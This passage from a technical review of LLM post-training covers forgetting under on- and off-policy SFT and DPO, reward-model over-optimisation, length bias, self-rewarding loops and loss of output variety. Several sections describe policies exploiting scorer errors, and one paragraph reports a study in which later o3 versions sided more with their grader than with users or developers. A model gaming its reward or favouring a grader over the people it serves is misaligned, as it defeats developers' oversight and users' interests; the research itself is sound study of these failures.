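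Another experiment in the post shows how quickly on-policy data becomes stale. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and used them, unfiltered, for SFT on the same model. The expected gradient at the first step is zero because the samples come from the model's own distribution, but IFEval scores fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from that distribution, so training on it shifts the model a little and makes the remaining samples off-policy.

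### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Two later studies found that the learning rate can matter more than the source of the training data. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited the case where SFT on MMLU had badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT on answers from outside the model matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with a Qwen model, similar changes lowered new-task accuracy by 1 point and preserved 9 points on earlier abilities.

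Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the starting model's own answers, but found that the model learned too little. The smaller batches may explain the difference, because they allow more updates in the same number of epochs.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the on-policy method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), in which a copy of the model sees a worked example and teaches the original, which doesn't see it. This method was less sensitive to its settings than SFT, but models trained with it could also forget a lot when the researchers chose settings only for performance on the new task.

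Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, more cleanly isolated the effect of who wrote the responses. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, using responses written by either the student or the teacher. At the lower of two learning rates, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the responses mattered much less than the learning rate. In further tests on arithmetic, training on the teacher's responses usually caused slightly less forgetting.

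These results show that a model can learn from another author's text without forgetting much. KL divergence could still be the cause of forgetting, because a lower learning rate may also keep the model closer to its starting point.

Other evidence suggests a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When trained on MMLU with its own answers, a small Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0. With outside answers, it lost 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2. Using a different measure of drift, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared an SFT run with an on-policy distillation run that had drifted almost exactly as far. The SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance, and the distilled model kept 95%.

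Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that one model retained more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though reinforcement learning produced a larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on the old tasks, and their reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model. KL divergence seems useful for spotting large differences between methods, but less reliable for choosing between similar ones.

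### Forgetting caused by on-policy training

On-policy training can also cause forgetting, because the data changes with the policy. If all the answers to a prompt are right, GRPO gets no training signal from it, so training no longer reinforces what the model already does well. On-policy preference data has the same weakness when the developer discards prompts whose answers all get the same score.

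In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best earlier and final success rates on each prompt. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on coding, the average gap was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one.

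Mixing earlier successful answers into later batches reduced forgetting, both in these SFT runs and in reinforcement learning. Some of the best data for retaining abilities may therefore come from older versions of the policy.

### Evidence from DPO

DPO often causes less forgetting than SFT, even with off-policy pairs. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. SFT caused the most damage, while DPO caused less and partly restored abilities when applied after SFT. The pairs came from curated datasets, so this advantage doesn't depend on the model writing its own responses. *Thomson* also reports that DPO on off-policy pairs preserved general abilities much better than SFT.

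Standard benchmarks can miss some of the decline in a model's earlier abilities. After training on legal data, one Qwen model in the *CapTrack* experiments improved by 0.4% on a demanding knowledge test, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) comes closer to measuring forgetting under on-policy DPO. It first trained a model on new documents, then used self-generated preference data to update what the model knew. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 6.3 points in the first stage and by 0.8 in the DPO stage. But half of the DPO data were general preference pairs meant to preserve earlier abilities, so including them may explain the small loss as much as using self-generated data does.

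When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, the model kept its benchmark average whether the chosen answers were its own or came from weaker models. The rejected answers came from another model in both cases, so a controlled test is still needed to compare fully self-generated pairs with outside pairs at several learning rates.

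## Scorer errors and loss of variety

When a model writes both responses in every pair, the scorer is the only source of new information about which one is better. Training therefore teaches the model the scorer's mistakes along with its correct rankings, and later rounds can compound those mistakes. Repeated selection can also make a model's responses so similar that they no longer form useful pairs.

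### How selection magnifies mistakes

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus a random error, where the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. If a response scores 2 points above average, its quality is on average only 1 point above. The other point is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The share of a gain in score that reflects quality is

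$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When quality and scorer noise have equal variance, noise makes up half of the expected gain in score, however many responses the developer samples. The best of eight scores averages 2.0 points above the mean, and 1.0 of that is quality. The best of 64 averages 3.3 points above the mean, and 1.7 of that is quality.

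Errors of this kind make selection less efficient, but they don't make the selected responses worse, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Preference labels are also fairly reliable when the score gap is wide. The scorer ranks two responses wrongly about 2% of the time when their scores are 4 points apart, compared with 31% when they are 1 point apart.

Scorer errors do more harm when their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. As a crude example, suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly, except that 1% of responses contain something that earns the top score regardless of quality. With 16 samples, the selected response is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, but with 64 the advantage falls to 1.2. With 400, it is hardly better than average, because the samples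 almost always include one of the faulty responses. Requiring a minimum score gap would not remove the resulting preference pairs, since the largest errors produce the widest gaps. Such errors might have contributed to the decline that Xiao and colleagues saw with large numbers of samples, although they attributed it to overfitting.

A KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting scorer errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when those errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence, so an extreme score for that response can outweigh the penalty. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is mainly a warning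 about future scorers.

With a fixed scorer, repeating the procedure has much the same effect as drawing more samples. If a policy learned to reproduce its own best-of-eight responses exactly, three rounds would match one round of best-of-512. In the example above, the share of faulty responses would rise from 1% to 8%, then 47%, then more than 99%. DPO doesn't copy the selected responses exactly, but it pushes the policy in the same direction.

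The errors can also grow from round to round, because the reward model learned from responses that an earlier policy wrote. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model's scores then keep rising with length beyond the point where extra length helps, and training moves the policy past that point.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

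To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled comparisons for smaller reward models, which then picked the best of up to 60,000 responses. As selection became stronger, the true reward, meaning the large model's score, rose and then fell, closely following

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. The true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at $d = a/b$. By this formula, the whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

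DPO uses no separate reward model during training, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on an existing dataset of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$. Under weak KL constraints, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline was worst for the smallest model. Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted how good its summaries were. The pairs came from a fixed dataset, so over-optimisation can occur even when a model isn't trained on its own samples.

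*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) came closer to on-policy preference training. In each of four rounds, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter policy generated new pairs of responses. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled them in place of people, and a new small reward model was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained against that reward model with PPO rather than DPO. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version tested.

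Restarting each round from the SFT model was the safest option. When each round continued from the last policy, the early damage was hard to undo, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. This matters for repeated DPO, which usually continues from the latest policy.

Some results are more reassuring. In the RS-DPO experiments, switching to a weaker reward model for a single round lowered scores by less than three points. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign that models exploited the reward model over repeated rounds of DPO, based on scores for mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness that stayed about the same. However, those tests mainly show that the models kept earlier abilities, and a model could pass them and still have learned to write answers that the reward model overrates.

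A policy can exploit a scorer's errors without aiming to please the scorer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues tested for that aim by teaching versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers another. Versions from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with the grader, but the experiment did not show the same effect for training on preference pairs.

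### Length bias

A bias toward long answers is the best-documented scorer error that training amplifies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured this bias in their method, DICE. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, ranked them by the model's own implicit rewards, and paired the highest with the lowest. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

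To correct this, they subtracted $\alpha$ points per character from each reward and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length difference closest to zero. A value of 0.023 brought it to −21 characters. The table shows the effect of one round of training on Zephyr-7B, whose initial win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.7%, or 12.7% when controlled for length.

| Length penalty α | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
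|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4% | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 9.1% | 14.4% | 876 |

Without the penalty, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Doubling the penalty made answers much shorter and removed most of the gain. Even the best penalty value is a compromise, because the method treats any average difference in length as bias, although longer answers are sometimes better.

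Other methods correct the loss instead of the data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length term to DPO and reports length-corrected win rates up to 15–20% higher. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter. But a policy can still exploit other cues after the loss is corrected for length. When Rafailov and colleagues tested a loss with a length correction, over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

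### Models that score themselves

A model can also score its own samples without an outside scorer. Because this removes an outside check, such methods need another way to keep the scores tied to what people want.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 70B to judge its own answers and trained it on the resulting pairs for two rounds of DPO. Both its answers and its judging improved. Outside guidance came from earlier supervised training on example answers and example evaluations, and the DPO rounds added none. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that if such a judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the policy starts to exploit it. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the model to judge its own judgements, but the feedback still comes from the same model.

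A simplified loop shows what can happen without an anchor. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference model. Putting this reward into the solution of the KL-regularised objective gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, that answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps if the more likely answer is usually right, but when that answer is wrong, the loop makes the mistake more likely.

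DICE has a similar weakness. It scores a response by how much the previous round of DPO raised its probability, so it tends to reward whatever that round taught, including mistakes. To counter this, DICE uses replay, mixing in pairs from the original preference dataset. Chen and colleagues call these pairs human preference data, although GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset they used. Zephyr did best when half of the pairs were replayed.

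Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7%, and a Llama-3 model's from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two rounds of further training on the original pairs alone lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0%, which is evidence for using the model's own samples. Replay mattered much less than the length penalty in the first round, when the win rate was 19.0% with replay and 18.9% without. The implicit rewards agreed with GPT-4o on 70% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, compared with 62% for a reward model trained on the same preference data. But Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

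*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) relies more heavily on the original dataset, which supplies 70% of each later round's pairs in the standard version, while the model supplies 30%. From both sources, it keeps the pairs with the widest implicit reward margins. It also averages the implicit rewards from two successive rounds, which limits the influence of one bad round. When outside pairs were filtered this way for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, its implicit rewards depended less on length. The test did not include the model's own pairs, so it doesn't show that the full loop removes length bias.

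The best amount of outside data seems to depend on the model. TinyLlama beat its SFT version in 74% of comparisons after standard SeRA, compared with 65% after ordinary iterative DPO. For Mistral-7B, SeRA did slightly worse than iterative DPO, with a win rate of 87% compared with 89%. When Ko and colleagues added more of Mistral's own pairs, bringing them to about three-quarters of the data, its win rate rose to 93%. The same change lowered TinyLlama's win rate to 70%.

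### Loss of variety

Besides leaving fewer useful pairs, repeated selection narrows the range of responses sampled in later rounds. If a model uses a good but unusual approach 2% of the time, it appears in about 15% of batches of eight samples. If training on other approaches lowers its share to 0.2%, it appears in fewer than 2% of batches, and later rounds have little chance to reinforce it. In theory, this can continue until the policy gives almost the same response every time.

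*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) measured the loss of variety over six rounds of DPO in which Mistral-7B trained on its own answers to mathematics questions. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer. The answers became steadily less varied in wording and meaning, and variety fell further with 50 samples per question than with 10. Accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K still rose by 10 to 12 points, but the chance that at least one of 50 answers was right hardly changed. The model had mostly become more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and had not learned to solve new problems.

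This decline can be avoided. Qin and colleagues kept the samples from all earlier rounds, removed outliers, and chose the most varied answers from the rest. With 50 samples per question, a measure of distinct phrases in correct GSM8K answers was 45% higher than under ordinary selection, and accuracy was about the same. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly selects varied responses from those whose reward passes a threshold.

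Training on data other than on-policy pairs can also reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning of a model's answers to the same prompt varied at different stages of training. They studied 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose DPO data comes mostly from other models. In the version trained to reason before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the losses were 38% and 23%. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on one coding test.

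### What the remedies cost

Using several scorers reduces errors that differ between them. In the example with equal variances, averaging four scorers with independent errors cuts the share of a score gain that is due to noise from a half to a fifth. It also quadruples the compute needed for scoring, and it doesn't correct a bias that all four share, such as a preference for length. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, this was not significantly better than using only the newest one, but larger reward models benefited more.

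Fresh labels can correct errors that appear as the policy changes, but they are expensive. Ko and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 labels for one earlier method at $34,000. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, which makes every round slower than the last. Gao and colleagues predicted that new labels would reduce the errors that cause the eventual decline, but not the ordinary noise in the scores.

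The returns from more labels also diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between responses from one 4-billion-parameter model, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 new responses from the same model. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. They did not train a policy on the selected responses, and they used a large reward model in place of human judges.

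Early stopping saves compute but gives up any improvement further training would have brought. It also requires a judge other than the scorer to tell when quality has peaked.

A larger $\beta$ also limits how much the model can improve. As in statistical rejection sampling, the right value depends on how much the developer trusts the scorer, so finding it can take several training runs. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training made reasoning models exploit their reward more during later online training.

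Mixing in outside data requires a good dataset and can bring back cues to who wrote each response. Reusing the model's own earlier samples avoids both problems and requires no new generation, but it keeps any labelling mistakes the scorer made.
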